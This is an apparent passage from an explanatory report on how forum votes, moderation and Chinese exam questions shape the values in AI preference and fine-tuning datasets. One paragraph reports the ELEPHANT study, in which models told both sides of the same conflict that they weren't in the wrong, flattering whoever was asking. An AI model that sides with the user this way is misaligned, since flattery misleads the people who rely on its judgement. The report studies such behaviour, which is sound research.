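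May and colleagues then recalculated everyone's score with equal points for questions and answers. The gap between men's and women's average scores halved, and the median woman scored slightly higher than the median man. Men still had the higher average because they were overrepresented among the top users.

Anthropic's practice pairs use votes on answers rather than reputation points, so the 10-to-5 rule doesn't directly affect the labels. Men's higher reward per answer could affect them, but it doesn't prove that voters favoured men. Men and women may answer different kinds of questions, or answer at different speeds, and voters may be responding to that.

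### What moderators and compilers remove

When a Reddit moderator removes a comment, other users see only the word "[removed]" where the text was. Anyone who collects the thread afterwards doesn't get the comment and can't usefully compare it with the replies around it.

The share of comments that moderators remove varies by forum. *Sub-Standards and Mal-Practices* (2023) compares comments under links to reliable and unreliable news sites, including more than 3.3 million that moderators had removed. On r/bicycling, moderators had removed 2% of the comments under reliable links and 19% of those under unreliable ones. On r/bitchute, a forum named after a video site known for conspiracy theories, they had removed only 0.5% of the comments under unreliable links.

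Comments under unreliable links tended to be more toxic, so the difference within r/bicycling partly reflects what people wrote. The contrast between the two forums still suggests that the same remark could stay up in one and be removed from the other, so choosing forums for a dataset also means choosing which moderators filter it.

Dataset compilers then filter the forum data. SHP excludes forums with fewer than 100,000 subscribers, which may include the main ones for a minority religion or a small country. Any dataset of paired answers also omits questions that received fewer than two replies, however many people cared about them.

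In the invented forum, suppose the moderators and the compiler together keep 90% of men's posts and 80% of women's, perhaps because the compiler favours topics that more men write about:

| | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 33 | 67 | 33% |
| Posts written | 33 | 134 | 20% |
| Posts kept | 26 | 121 | 18% |

The effects of the steps multiply, so several modest gaps can combine into a large one. The gaps can also offset each other. If the compiler had chosen forums where women write most of the posts, women's final share could have been above 33%.

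Chinese law also requires platforms to delete content that the state forbids. If Zhihu's users wrote answers on both sides of a political question and the site deleted one side, a dataset compiled later would contain only the other. A model trained to imitate those answers would learn the permitted position. Labels comparing the surviving answers wouldn't show what users thought of the deleted ones.

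### From demographics to values

We can't tell what a forum's writers value just from knowing that most of them are men. Suppose 60% of women and 50% of men hold some view, and women write 20% of the posts, as in the invented example. In a population with equal numbers of women and men, 55% would hold the view. On the forum, 52% of posts would come from people who hold it. The difference is only three points because the women and men mostly held similar views.

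Now suppose that people who hold the view also post twice as often as people of the same gender who don't. Their share of the posts rises from 52% to 68%, while women's share rises only from 20% to 21%. Somebody who checked only the gender balance would see almost no difference between the two forums. Demographic figures can therefore exaggerate or miss a distortion in values.

There is some evidence that people choose platforms partly by their politics. Gottfried and Park report that 26% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans used X in 2023, compared with 19% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans in 2025. The population's age, gender and education change too slowly to explain this reversal, so people's attitudes to the platform probably played a large part. The same could happen on any forum, in which case a dataset's political balance would depend on the year its posts were written.

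The Democratic lean among Reddit's users is harder to interpret. Gottfried and Park report the share of users in each party without controlling for age or education, and Reddit attracts young people and graduates, who are also more likely to be Democrats. To learn whether Reddit's users think differently from other people like them, a researcher would have to compare users and non-users of the same age, gender and education. Even that comparison would describe all users, most of whom may never post.

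People who post can also differ from others in their own demographic group. The women who answer questions on Stack Overflow are probably more confident of their expertise than the women who only read, given the barriers that Ford and colleagues found. Adding more answers from the same women would raise women's share of a dataset without adding the views of those who only read.

*Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) takes a more direct approach by comparing what members of r/politics believe with what appears on the forum, where every submission has to link to an article and use its headline. The researchers surveyed 550 people through Prolific, which recruits paid participants, and asked the political leanings of the 218 who called themselves active members and passed a quiz about the forum. They then took 50,000 posts from 2022 and 2023 and rated the political slant of the 59% that linked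 to outlets whose slant was known.

Comparing members with posts can reveal a gap that no breakdown by age or gender would show. But a member may link to an article to criticise it, and an outlet's slant is a crude guide to any one story. The measure also leaves out comments and votes, which are the parts of Reddit that SHP uses.

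## What does a forum vote measure?

A vote on Reddit records that somebody clicked an arrow beside a comment. They may have found the comment correct or funny, or they may have noticed it only because it was at the top of the page. The vote doesn't record the reason, so anyone who uses votes as labels has to decide when a difference between two scores shows that readers preferred one comment to the other.

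### How SHP turns votes into labels

Reddit's score for a comment is 1 plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. Early comments tend to score higher because more people see them, so Stanford's researchers kept a pair of comments for SHP only if the later one had the higher score, and labelled it better. One line of the dataset's documentation has this rule backwards, but the time differences in the data match the rule as described here.

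Take an invented thread with three comments:

| Comment | Time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9:00 | 300 |
| B | 9:05 | 120 |
| C | 10:00 | 200 |

A outscored B and C, but it was posted before both, so the rule drops both of its pairs and the most popular comment in the thread doesn't appear in the dataset. C outscored B despite being posted 55 minutes later, so that pair stays, with C labelled better.

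Under this rule the winner is never the earlier comment, so any trait that is more common in late comments will also be more common among winners. For example, if late commenters write longer replies because they took more time, SHP's winners will be longer on average even if voters don't care about length, and a reward model will learn to favour long answers.

In the raspberry example, the enzyme comment appeared two seconds after the comment about stains. A two-second head start can't explain scores of 340 and 166, so the rule has worked. But it doesn't correct for the effect of early votes. As *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) explains, Reddit orders the comments in a thread by their votes, which makes the popular ones more visible. If the first few readers happened to like the enzyme comment, later readers would have seen it first.

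SHP also requires every comment to have a score of at least 2, so the labels mostly show which of two fairly well-liked comments readers preferred. They contain little about what readers reject. SHP includes up to 50 comments from each post, which could produce 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. The actual number is much smaller, but a busy thread still contributes more pairs than a quiet one.

A model with three billion parameters, trained on all 18 forums, predicts the winner in 72–73% of SHP's test pairs. Accuracy ranges from 65% to 80% across forums, and Stanford warns that a model trained on cooking votes will do badly on votes about cars. Some of what the model learns is evidently specific to one forum. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, a larger successor, adds Stack Exchange to the Reddit data.

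### What one early vote can do

In 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor published a randomised test of early votes. They worked for five months with a Reddit-like news-discussion site that they couldn't name for legal reasons. According to the encyclopedia article *Social influence bias*, they randomly divided 101,281 comments into three groups, in which 4,049 received an upvote, 1,942 received a downvote, and the rest served as a control.

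MIT News reported that the next person to see a comment with the extra upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the next person to see an untreated comment. Comments with the extra upvote had final ratings 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to end up with a very high rating. The extra downvote also led to more downvotes, but other readers responded with enough upvotes to cancel the effect.

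This herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun". SHP's largest forums cover engineering, cooking and baking, which don't match any of these categories well, so the 25% figure may not apply to them.

The extra upvote could have changed readers' opinions, or it could have attracted a more generous set of voters. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says the team could tell these apart because it observed the same users repeatedly. It found little sign that the treatment brought in different kinds of voters, but the proportion of upvotes did change within groups of users, so at least part of the effect came from changed opinions. Some of the votes behind a label in a preference dataset are then responses to earlier votes rather than independent judgements.

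A similar experiment on Reddit had different results. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, one random upvote raised a post's final score by about 11% on average but didn't raise comments' scores. One random downvote lowered posts' scores by about 5% and comments' scores by about 37%, whereas readers on the other site corrected the early downvote. In both experiments, a single vote could change the final score.

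SHP labels are most at risk when the two comments' scores are close, as a rough calculation shows. If an early downvote lowers a comment's final score by 37%, the comment would have scored about 1 / (1 − 0.37) ≈ 1.6 times as much without it. The stain comment would have reached about 265, still well short of 340. But if a comment with an early downvote lost by 100 to 110, it would have reached about 160 without that vote. The pair would then not have entered SHP, because the higher-scoring comment would also have been the earlier one.

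This is a reason to ignore narrow leads, and the Stanford researchers suggest using only pairs in which the winner has at least twice the loser's score. When they did this for AskCulinary, with at most five pairs per post, the model predicted most kinds of test pair better despite having less training data. A twofold lead would remain after correcting for the average effect of one early vote, but might not after correcting for several. The researchers also acknowledge that the labels might have been different if voters had not seen the current score.

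### What voters reward

Movva and colleagues applied their method to SHP after removing questions with objectively correct answers. After the small network found a recurring difference between paired comments, a language model read five pairs that showed it strongly and described it in words. A second language model used the description to label as many as 300 other pairs. The researchers kept a feature only if those labels matched the network's output, then estimated how much it changed a comment's chance of winning, holding length constant.

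| Feature of a Reddit comment | Change in win rate | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Anecdote or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10% | 18% |
| A definite answer without qualifications | +8% | 12% |
| Informal language or slang | +7% | 10% |
| A witty joke or one-liner instead of advice | +3% | 11% |

The change compares pairs where a comment has more of the feature than the other comment with pairs where it has less. When two comments are otherwise evenly matched, +10% means the more anecdotal one wins about 55% of the time. These tendencies are modest, and many plain, practical comments win.

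Training can exaggerate them, as in the earlier example of two communities that disagreed about jokes. With the same settings, a model trained to the optimum would use anecdotes about 88% of the time if they won 55% of comparisons. The much smaller advantage for jokes would raise their share from 50% to about 65%.

Movva and colleagues also had a model label the same features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset, to see whether preferences matched across datasets. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and on LMArena, a site where visitors compare chatbots' answers, but less likely in HH-RLHF and PRISM. PRISM's participants disliked an informal tone more than any other feature compared. Reddit voters favoured comments that took a critical stance and emphasised harms, while Community Alignment's annotators preferred answers without that emphasis.

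SHP and PRISM differ in almost everything besides who judged the responses, so comparing them doesn't show that Reddit users have a better sense of humour than paid annotators. On Reddit, people joke with each other in public, often in forums where joking is part of the fun, such as AskScienceFiction, which supplies 32,945 of SHP's pairs. In PRISM, a chatbot may be making the joke in reply to a question about abortion, and someone who upvotes jokes on Reddit could easily reject that one.

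Movva and colleagues acknowledge that these are only correlations. Experienced cooks might write more casually and give better advice, in which case slang would predict votes even if nobody cared about slang. SHP's timing rule could produce a similar false signal if late comments were more anecdotal than early ones. Controlling for length rules out only one such explanation. A direct test would hide the scores and show randomly chosen readers the same comment with and without the slang.

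Community Alignment reports that answers emphasising sustainability won 34% less often, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. The annotators were probably rejecting the digression, but a reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalise environmental concern in general.

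### Would another forum vote the same way?

Different Reddit forums have different voters. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *COMPO*, collected about 1.4 million pairs from 187 forums in five groups. Forums in the same group discuss similar subjects, but their users may want different answers. The paper's example is a question about immigration, with one answer that would do well on r/askliberal and another that would do well on r/Conservative. *COMPO* keeps SHP's timing rule, requires the winner to have at least twice the loser's score, and takes at most five pairs from each thread.

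The immigration example is an illustration, not a measured result. Identical comments rarely appear in both forums, so the researchers tested the idea indirectly. They trained one reward model on the question and comments, and another on the same text plus the forum's name. If forums reward different things, the name should help predict which comment won.

They also tuned a language model on the pairs, once with the forum's name and once without it, and asked GPT-4 which version's answer would get more upvotes in that forum.

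| Group of forums | Correct predictions without the name | Correct predictions with the name | GPT-4 chose the answer from the model given the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% | 55% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% | 62% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% | 60% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% | 57% |
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% | 56% |

Including the forum's name improved predictions by at most 1.2 percentage points. The gain may be small because forums agree on most comments, since a reply that ignores the question will do badly almost anywhere. Another possible reason is that the question often reveals the forum. Kumar and colleagues found some support for this second explanation. The model with the name beat the model without it more often when the forum was harder to guess from the question.

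The results for the tuned models are clearer. When the researchers gave the model the wrong forum's name, GPT-4 preferred its answers to those written with the right name only 41–48% of the time, and the figure was lowest in politics. But GPT-4 was guessing how each forum would vote, and it may have picked whichever answer sounded more like its own idea of a conservative or a historian.

Human raters also preferred the answers from the model given the forum's name, by 46.5% to 37.1%, with the rest tied. On r/Conservative the margin was 50.6% to 27.6%. But the raters were guessing too, because Kumar and colleagues couldn't recruit enough members of each forum. They looked for similar people instead and asked those who didn't know the forum to browse it for five to ten minutes. Only 13% of the raters used the forum daily.

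These experiments make it likely that forums differ in what they reward, particularly in politics, but they don't measure how much the same comment's score would change from one forum to another. If a dataset pools forums without recording their names, a reward model trained on it has to learn a compromise between their preferences whenever a question could have come from more than one forum.

### Are fifteen million votes a general preference?

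In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to learn a general model of human preferences from forum votes. They trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, one each on Quora, Reddit and Stack Exchange, using 800,000 pairs of replies per forum and not requiring the winning reply to be the later one. They then tested how often each copy agreed with other judgements, where random guessing would score 50%.

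| Source of the votes | Agreement with LMArena users | Agreement with known correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% |

Reddit voters and LMArena users both like jokes and an informal tone, but a model trained on Reddit's votes was only slightly better than chance at predicting LMArena users' choices. Training on Stack Exchange votes worked best, so the team collected about 15 million pairs from that network for the main experiment. The large-scale training did not use Reddit or Quora votes.

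The main experiment used models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. With more data, predictions improved steadily on tests of spotting planted errors or answers that miss the point. On tests of mathematics, code and factual knowledge, the largest model improved throughout, while the smallest didn't improve on any.

Training on more forum votes didn't improve models of any size on subjective tests, which used the choices of LMArena users, trained annotators and GPT-4. The 72-billion-parameter model did no better on these tests than the 7-billion-parameter model.

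Wang and colleagues suspect style is part of the reason. Early in training, their model agreed with voters on about 82% of the pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. With more data it relied less on length, while LMArena users and GPT-4 kept favoring longer answers. After the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model generally did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, but more data still didn't help, and they leave open why.

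Training on votes was more useful as preparation for other preference data. After further training on about 7,000 annotated pairs, the 72-billion-parameter model matched LMArena users' choices 66.7% of the time if it had first been trained on votes and 64.8% if it hadn't. With 800,000 pairs instead, the advantage shrank to less than one percentage point. Askell and colleagues had found a similar pattern with their smaller models.

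Alibaba also tried the method in its internal training process, where it raised one model's creative writing score from 73.5 to 78.1 and its code score from 56.6 to 64.5. So at least one major developer was still experimenting with forum votes in 2025, though this doesn't show that any released model used them.

Wang and colleagues argue that votes are a better foundation than labels from a few annotators, who bring their own ideas of a good answer. They write that "we don't truly understand human preferences ourselves", so a model should learn from choices people make naturally. They point out that training on mathematics votes alone worked about as well as training on the whole network, and that a lead of one or two votes was about as informative as a lead of eleven or more. From this they conclude that human preferences don't depend much on the subject.

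The mathematics result is impressive, but it has a simpler explanation. People who vote on answers about algebra, programming or grammar all tend to reward correct, clear and relevant answers, and these qualities are useful nearly everywhere. A model could learn them without learning whether voters think a son should give up a job abroad for his father. The flat results on subjective tests fit this explanation. The tests don't measure cultural values, and Wang and colleagues list cultural tendencies among the influences they couldn't control for.

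Votes may also reflect the judgement of a small group. Most of the replies that Wang's team collected had fewer than ten upvotes, so a typical label may depend on a handful of people. Over 90% of survey respondents from the forum network's best-known site were men. Fifteen million such labels cover many questions, but they don't make the voters more representative.

Wang and colleagues also argue that when an existing reward model disagrees with the voters, the disagreement reflects genuine human preferences, and developers shouldn't filter it out as noise. Their evidence is that a model trained only on pairs with such disagreements ranked answers the tests counted as bad above those they counted as good, in some cases at least three quarters of the time.

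But random votes would have given the same result. Suppose voters tossed a coin for every pair, and a researcher kept only the pairs where the coin toss differed from the reward model's choice. A model trained on those labels would learn the opposite of the reward model's preferences. The experiment shows that filtering with a reward model imposes that model's preferences, which is a good reason to be careful with such filters, but it can't show that the discarded votes measured anything.

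*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that votes contain something written standards miss. The researchers tried to predict which texts people reward, from mathematical answers to short stories. One model used only criteria that a language model could put into words, such as whether a story's rhythm holds up when read aloud. Another also learned directly from the texts and their outcomes. The written criteria accounted for 57% of the preference the researchers could predict for stories rated by crowds, and all of it for best-of lists chosen by experts.

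This supports Wang's view that a list of rules would lose part of what voters like, but it doesn't show that the missing part is worth copying. Spangher and colleagues tested a model on r/WritingPrompts, where people write stories in response to a prompt. They scored it by how often it ranked a popular story above an unpopular one, so guessing would score 0.5. The model's score fell from 0.79 to about 0.74 once they controlled for features they judged irrelevant to quality, which means roughly a sixth of its advantage over guessing had come from those features.

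### Moral verdicts on r/AmItheAsshole

On most forums a vote expresses a moral opinion only indirectly, if at all, but r/AmItheAsshole exists for moral judgement. People describe a conflict from their own lives, and after 18 hours the forum labels the post with the verdict from the top-voted comment. An early vote can therefore affect the official verdict as well as a comment's position on the page.

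In *Scruples* (2020), Nicholas Lourie, Ronan Le Bras and Yejin Choi collected 625,000 verdicts on 32,000 of these stories. They counted the verdicts in the comments, so the dataset records how divided the commenters were, which the single official verdict doesn't show. It still reflects only the people who chose to comment, and they had heard only the writer's side.

*Delphi* (2021), a model from the Allen Institute for AI, learned to make moral judgements from 1.7 million examples. Some of the situations in these examples came from the forum, but paid workers supplied the judgements. Reddit users therefore influenced which moral problems Delphi learned about, but critics were mostly wrong to say that it had learned its morals from Reddit.

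Researchers now use the forum mainly to test finished models. Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen asked seven models to assign blame in more than 10,000 of its disputes (*Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, 2025). The models' verdicts differed substantially from the forum's and from one another's, though each model was fairly consistent when asked about the same dispute again.

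In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models both sides of the same conflict, each time as if the user were the person telling the story. In 48% of cases, the models told both people that they weren't in the wrong. A model that had simply absorbed the verdicts of r/AmItheAsshole would have blamed the same person whoever was asking. The forum's commenters aren't known for siding with the poster, but these models seem to have learned to side with the user.

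## Whose values does an exam question carry?

The votes in AskCulinary's raspberry thread show some disagreement, because plenty of people also liked the lower-scoring comment. An exam question doesn't record disagreement about its answer. A few officials or experts choose the question and write the options, and their answer key gives full marks to one option and usually nothing to the rest.

Students' exam answers show what they think the examiner wants, not what they prefer. If the official answer to a question on whether the state or the market should set grain prices is "the state", 100 students who have all revised will choose it, even if 60 of them privately favour the market. Developers copy the answer key rather than the students' papers, so a student who refuses to answer has no effect on the data either.

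### Who sets China's exams?

About 12.9 million people sat China's college entrance exam, the gaokao, in June 2026, according to *Good Luck in the Gaokao* (2026), an editorial on the Chinese news site Huanqiu. An examinations authority under the Education Ministry sets the national papers. The authority said in Huanqiu's *Is Gaokao Maths Hard?* (2026) that the mathematics questions stay within the national curriculum and that each topic's share of the paper roughly matches its share of teaching time.

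The civil service has a national exam, and provinces hold their own. In Guangdong, the provincial Communist Party's organisation department and the government's human resources department run the exam together. Guangdong's *2026 Civil Service Recruitment Notice* (2025) requires applicants to support the constitution, the Party's leadership and the socialist system.

Candidates take an essay paper and a multiple-choice aptitude test. The *Xinjiang 2026 Civil Service Exam Syllabus* (2026) divides the aptitude test into political theory, general knowledge, language, mathematics, reasoning and data analysis. One stated aim is to guide candidates to become firm believers in Xi Jinping Thought, the Party's official doctrine. The *Guangdong 2024 Civil Service Exam Syllabus* states the same aim in almost the same words.

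One of the Xinjiang sample questions lists four statements about national security and asks which is incorrect. The answer is the statement that China should put safety first and emergency response foremost. The explanation is that the report to the Party's 2022 congress has "prevention" where this option has "emergency response". There are good arguments for preferring prevention, but a candidate can answer correctly just by remembering the report.

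Another question quotes a speech that Xi Jinping gave in Xinjiang in September 2025 about guiding people of all ethnic groups towards "correct" views. Candidates have to pick which subjects those views concern. The right answer is the state, history, ethnicity, culture and religion, and an option that leaves out only history is wrong.

Political items of this kind also appear outside Xinjiang. The *Chongqing 2025 Civil Service Exam Syllabus* and the *Anhui 2025 Civil Service Exam Syllabus* share a sample question that lists five statements about "Chinese-style modernisation" and asks how many are correct. The answer given in the Chongqing syllabus is three. The statement that China's modernisation follows a model common to all countries is presumably one of the two wrong ones.

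Much of the aptitude test has nothing to do with the Party. The Xinjiang samples include a question about food preservatives, a calculation about boats on a river, and an analogy in which soy sauce is to beans as juice is to fruit. The essay paper varies with the post. Candidates for provincial posts must analyse a problem from several angles, while those for county and township posts must show that they can grasp what the organisation intends and carry it out.

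The Xinjiang syllabus does not name individual question-writers. The values in a political question therefore belong to an institution, and the answer marked correct would probably be the same if someone else had written the question.

### How COIG turned exams into alignment data

*Chinese Open Instruction Generalist* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes COIG, a collection of about 200,000 Chinese examples for supervised fine-tuning. Around 62,000 come from the gaokao, middle school entrance exams and civil service exams. The researchers also hired 223 Chinese college students to check, correct and rate data.

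Annotators divided each exam question into six parts: the instruction, any reading passage, the question, the answer, an explanation of the answer, and the subject. The explanation could matter more than the answer, because a model that imitates only the letter B learns little about why B is right. A model that also imitates an explanation like the one about "prevention" is being trained to settle a policy question by quoting the Party.

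The exam questions come mainly from Chinese, English, politics, biology, history and geography. Very few come from mathematics, physics or chemistry, because the symbols in those subjects were hard to annotate. Reinforcement learning data has the opposite balance, so the same country's exams can supply very different material depending on which questions are convenient to process.

Zhang and colleagues also built a separate set of examples to teach values. They expected translated English datasets to give poor results, and mentioned that English-speaking countries often encourage young adults to move out, while many Chinese-speaking communities accept or encourage staying with the family.

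They began with 50 examples, or seeds, picked by hand from Chinese textbooks and exams on ethics. They then used Self-Instruct, a method in which a language model writes new examples modelled on existing ones, to produce about 3,000. That is 60 examples for every seed, so a single choice by the researchers could affect a good deal of the set. They had three rules for choosing material:

- The values had to be ones that most Chinese speakers would accept wherever they live, not the customs of one region.
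- Propaganda, religious teaching and anything connected with a disputed claim had to stay out.
- An example had to do more than explain a proverb or quotation, since other kinds of training data would probably cover those.

The rules applied only to the value set. The exam set is about 20 times larger and politics is one of its main subjects, but the paper doesn't describe a similar filter for it. A developer who trained on all of COIG could therefore reintroduce much of what the second rule removed.

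There are also 19,470 regional samples for users in China, which include many terms that only people there use. Zhang and colleagues took the regional material mainly from web text in its original form. If a developer combined the regional and shared sets without reweighting them, 87% of the examples would be regional.

### Is a textbook common ground?

Zhang and colleagues chose ethics textbooks and exams because they believed that most of the content already took account of the common ground between different communities. They mention China's 56 minorities. (The official count is 55 minorities and the Han majority.)

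This argument has some merit. A textbook for children from every ethnic group has to avoid insulting any of them, and an ethics question that many parents found offensive might soon be dropped. The second rule should also have removed anything the researchers recognised as disputed.

Officials may put a statement in a textbook because people already agree with it, or because they don't yet and the government wants them to. Telling which is the case would require asking people from different communities what they think, and Zhang and colleagues report no such survey. Their argument is also about communities within China, but they present the set as shared values for the whole Chinese-speaking world, which includes Taiwan and much of Singapore.

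The paper prints two examples of value data. One is a question about the correct ways to deal with stress at work. The right answers are to stay optimistic with a proper attitude to work, and to rest during holidays. Complaining is a wrong answer because it magnifies negative feelings. In the other example, a headmaster has to write a notice because pupils playing football and basketball are disturbing others. Its rules are to keep the playground quiet, book facilities in advance, and enter the courts only when a teacher is in charge.

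Both answers favour adapting to an institution over asking it to change, though few people would call either one propaganda. Someone with an impossible workload might think that complaining to the manager is the right response, and pupils might have their own ideas about what playgrounds are for. The preference for adapting may be widely shared, or it may just be one that schools and employers like. Two examples can't show how common it is among the 3,000, but they show that an answer can favour one side of a disagreement even when it looks uncontroversial.

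### What happened when China changed its politics textbooks?

In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied a case in which a government rewrote textbooks with the stated purpose of changing students' beliefs. Almost every province introduced the new high school politics books between 2004 and 2010. The chair of the committee that rewrote them called the work "an act at the state level".

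The word "election" appeared twice in the old books the researchers examined and 120 times in the new ones, while "market economy" fell from 208 appearances to 67. The official outline of what the gaokao would test changed in the same direction, which gave students a strong reason to learn the new material.

Provinces switched in different years, and within a province students who started high school a year apart used different books. This allowed Cantoni and colleagues to separate the effect of the books from differences between provinces and between year groups. In simplified form, they estimated

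attitude = year-group effect + province effect + β × (1 for new books, 0 for old) + individual variation

Suppose trust in officials rises by 0.30 from one year group to the next in a province that switches books, and by 0.05 in a province that doesn't. The estimate of β is then 0.25, the part of the rise beyond the general trend.

A survey in spring 2013 covered 1,954 undergraduates at Peking University, of whom 1,335 had used the new textbooks and 619 the old. About 94% picked out the cover of the textbook assigned to their province and year group.

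| Attitude | Estimated effect of the new books |
|---|---|
| Trust in government officials | +0.25 standard deviations |
| Seeing China as democratic | +0.21 standard deviations |
| Seeing officials as public-spirited and bribery as less common | +0.16 standard deviations |
| Not agreeing that a market economy is always best | +8.7 percentage points |
| Multi-ethnic view of Chinese identity | +0.06 standard deviations, not significant |
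| Support for protecting the environment | −0.16 standard deviations, not significant |

An effect of 0.25 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. On the market question, by these figures, about 64% of the students would have been sceptical without the new books. The books therefore persuaded about 24% of the rest (8.7 of the remaining 36 in every hundred). The median persuasion rate across the questions was 8%.

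Cantoni and colleagues tried to keep students from repeating memorised answers by asking for opinions in a form unlike exam questions, and the answers were spread across the whole scale. Trust in banks, foreign investors and other non-governmental bodies didn't change, so the new books hadn't made students more trusting in general.

The evidence is weaker in other respects. Only 18.6% of the university's undergraduates responded, and all of them had done exceptionally well in exams, so they may have absorbed more of the books than most students. In a follow-up survey of 347 students who hadn't responded the first time, 8 of 12 effects were in the same direction as before. If the books had no real effect on trust in officials, the chance of a gap this large would be 0.6% by the main method, but about 6% by a more cautious one that allows for similarities among students from the same province.

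Even so, the study is a problem for the idea that textbooks record common ground, because the new books changed some students' minds. They shouldn't have if they only described what students already believed. The environmental result is also a problem for this idea, because the new books urged students to protect the environment, but students who used them were no more inclined to do so. A model trained to imitate those books could sound greener than the people who had studied them.

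COIG's value seeds came from ethics material, and the researchers tried to exclude propaganda, so its 3,000 examples are probably much less political than these textbooks. But ethics and politics overlap here, because officials designed the politics curriculum for "moral and ideological education". The finding is also about teenagers, who had three years of lessons and an important exam ahead of them. It doesn't show how much training on the same pages would change a language model's attitudes, and the COIG paper reports no experiment that tests this.

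### When equally able students get different scores

Values can also enter an exam through what question writers assume people know. Test designers check for this by looking for differential item functioning (DIF), where students of equal ability from different groups have different chances of getting a question right.

A gap between two groups' results isn't enough to show DIF. Suppose 75% of group A and 25% of group B are high scorers on the test as a whole, and the rest are low scorers. The table gives the share who answer each of two questions correctly.

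| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1, high scorers | 80% | 80% |
| Question 1, low scorers | 40% | 40% |
| Question 1, everyone | 70% | 50% |
| Question 2, high scorers | 80% | 65% |
| Question 2, low scorers | 40% | 25% |
| Question 2, everyone | 70% | 35% |

Question 1 has a 20-point gap but no differential item functioning (DIF), because students with similar scores do equally well on it whichever group they belong to. Question 2 has a 15-point DIF at both score levels. It might, for instance, use a word that is more familiar in group A's homes.

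Researchers have long disagreed about differential item functioning (DIF) in the SAT, the American college admissions test. In 2003 Roy Freedle, of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which develops the test, argued that it was biased against African American students. He thought that easy verbal questions relied on everyday words, which different communities use differently, while hard questions used rarer words that most people learn at school. African American students therefore did worse on the easy questions than white students with the same overall score. He proposed an additional score based only on the harder half of the test.

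Freedle's ETS colleagues Dorans and Zeller (2004) disagreed. In *Examining Freedle's Claims About Bias and His Proposed Solution*, they criticised his data, measurements and scoring, and their own analyses of the same older tests didn't match his. The effects became much smaller when they analysed the data correctly.

*Examining the Relationship Between Differential Item Functioning and Item Difficulty* (Kulick and Hu, 1989), an ETS study, had already found a link between question difficulty and DIF in nine administrations of the SAT. Santelices and Wilson (2010), in *Unfair Treatment?*, repeated Freedle's work with more recent tests and confirmed the pattern for African American and white students on verbal questions. Critics objected to their statistics too. It seems fairly safe to conclude that some verbal questions worked differently for the two groups, but it is much less clear how large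 the effect was or whether it justified a new score.

Differential item functioning (DIF) would miss the most political exam questions. If every well-prepared candidate has memorised the Party congress report, those who agree with it and those who don't will do equally well on the national security question, and its DIF will be zero. The method also compares each question with the rest of the test, so it can't detect a slant that all the questions share.

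A developer who trains on exam questions usually can't check for DIF, because the data contains the answer key but not the examinees' answers. None of COIG's six parts records who got a question right. A model might learn to assume group A's vocabulary from questions like the second one in the table, but the SAT studies don't test this because they are about students.

### What can a mathematics or logic question carry?

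The answer to the boat calculation in the Xinjiang syllabus is 24 hours, and examiners everywhere would accept it. If the answer key were all that mattered, mathematics would carry almost no cultural values.

But a question also has a setting. *The Gaokao Tests More Than Scores*, a 2026 article by Guangming Daily, mentions a problem that used the 108 pagodas at Qingtongxia to test arithmetic sequences. People's Daily (2026) praises physics questions about the robotic arm on China's space station and the efficiency of electric cars. These settings present Chinese landmarks and achievements as familiar, and the ones about technology may also encourage some national pride.

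How much of this could reach a model depends on the training method. When a program rewards only the final number, a correct answer to a problem about pagodas gets the same reward as a correct answer to one about rows of theatre seats. With supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates the written solution and might become more likely to use Chinese examples elsewhere. A researcher could test this by training two copies of a model on the same problems with different cultural settings, but none of the exam and benchmark studies discussed in this section did so.

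Reasoning questions leave more room for values. One Xinjiang question defines environmental harm that carries legal liability as pollution from human activity that causes someone a loss. Candidates must choose the case that fits. The right answer is a company vehicle that spills oil into a fishpond, causing several hundred thousand yuan of losses. One wrong answer describes residents living 20 metres from a ring road who believe that the noise at night exceeds the limit and is damaging their health. According to the explanation, traffic noise varies too much for the cause to be clear.

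This is defensible as an exercise in applying a definition, because the question gives test results and a sum of money for the oil spill but only the residents' own impression for their complaint. Someone who lives beside a ring road might have written the question differently, though, and a model that imitates the explanation also gets an example of whose complaint counts as proven.

Exam questions could also teach a model to expect one right answer. Another Xinjiang question describes research in which animals infected with a gum bacterium had damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, and asks what follows. The official answer is that people with severe gum disease have a higher risk of cognitive impairment or dementia. A careful scientist would say that an animal study doesn't establish this, but candidates have to choose one of four options, and the other three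 are worse.

A person who passes the exam knows they were following the rules of a test. A model might instead learn to answer confidently whenever a question seems to call for it, including when the question is about what children owe their parents. This is plausible but untested.

Exams are becoming more open-ended. People's Daily reports that some questions in the 2026 gaokao no longer had a single answer, and that markers gave credit for the reasoning. Developers who rely on automatic checking are likely to leave such questions out, so the exam questions in training data may be more rigid than the exams they came from.

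### Which cultures do exam questions assume?

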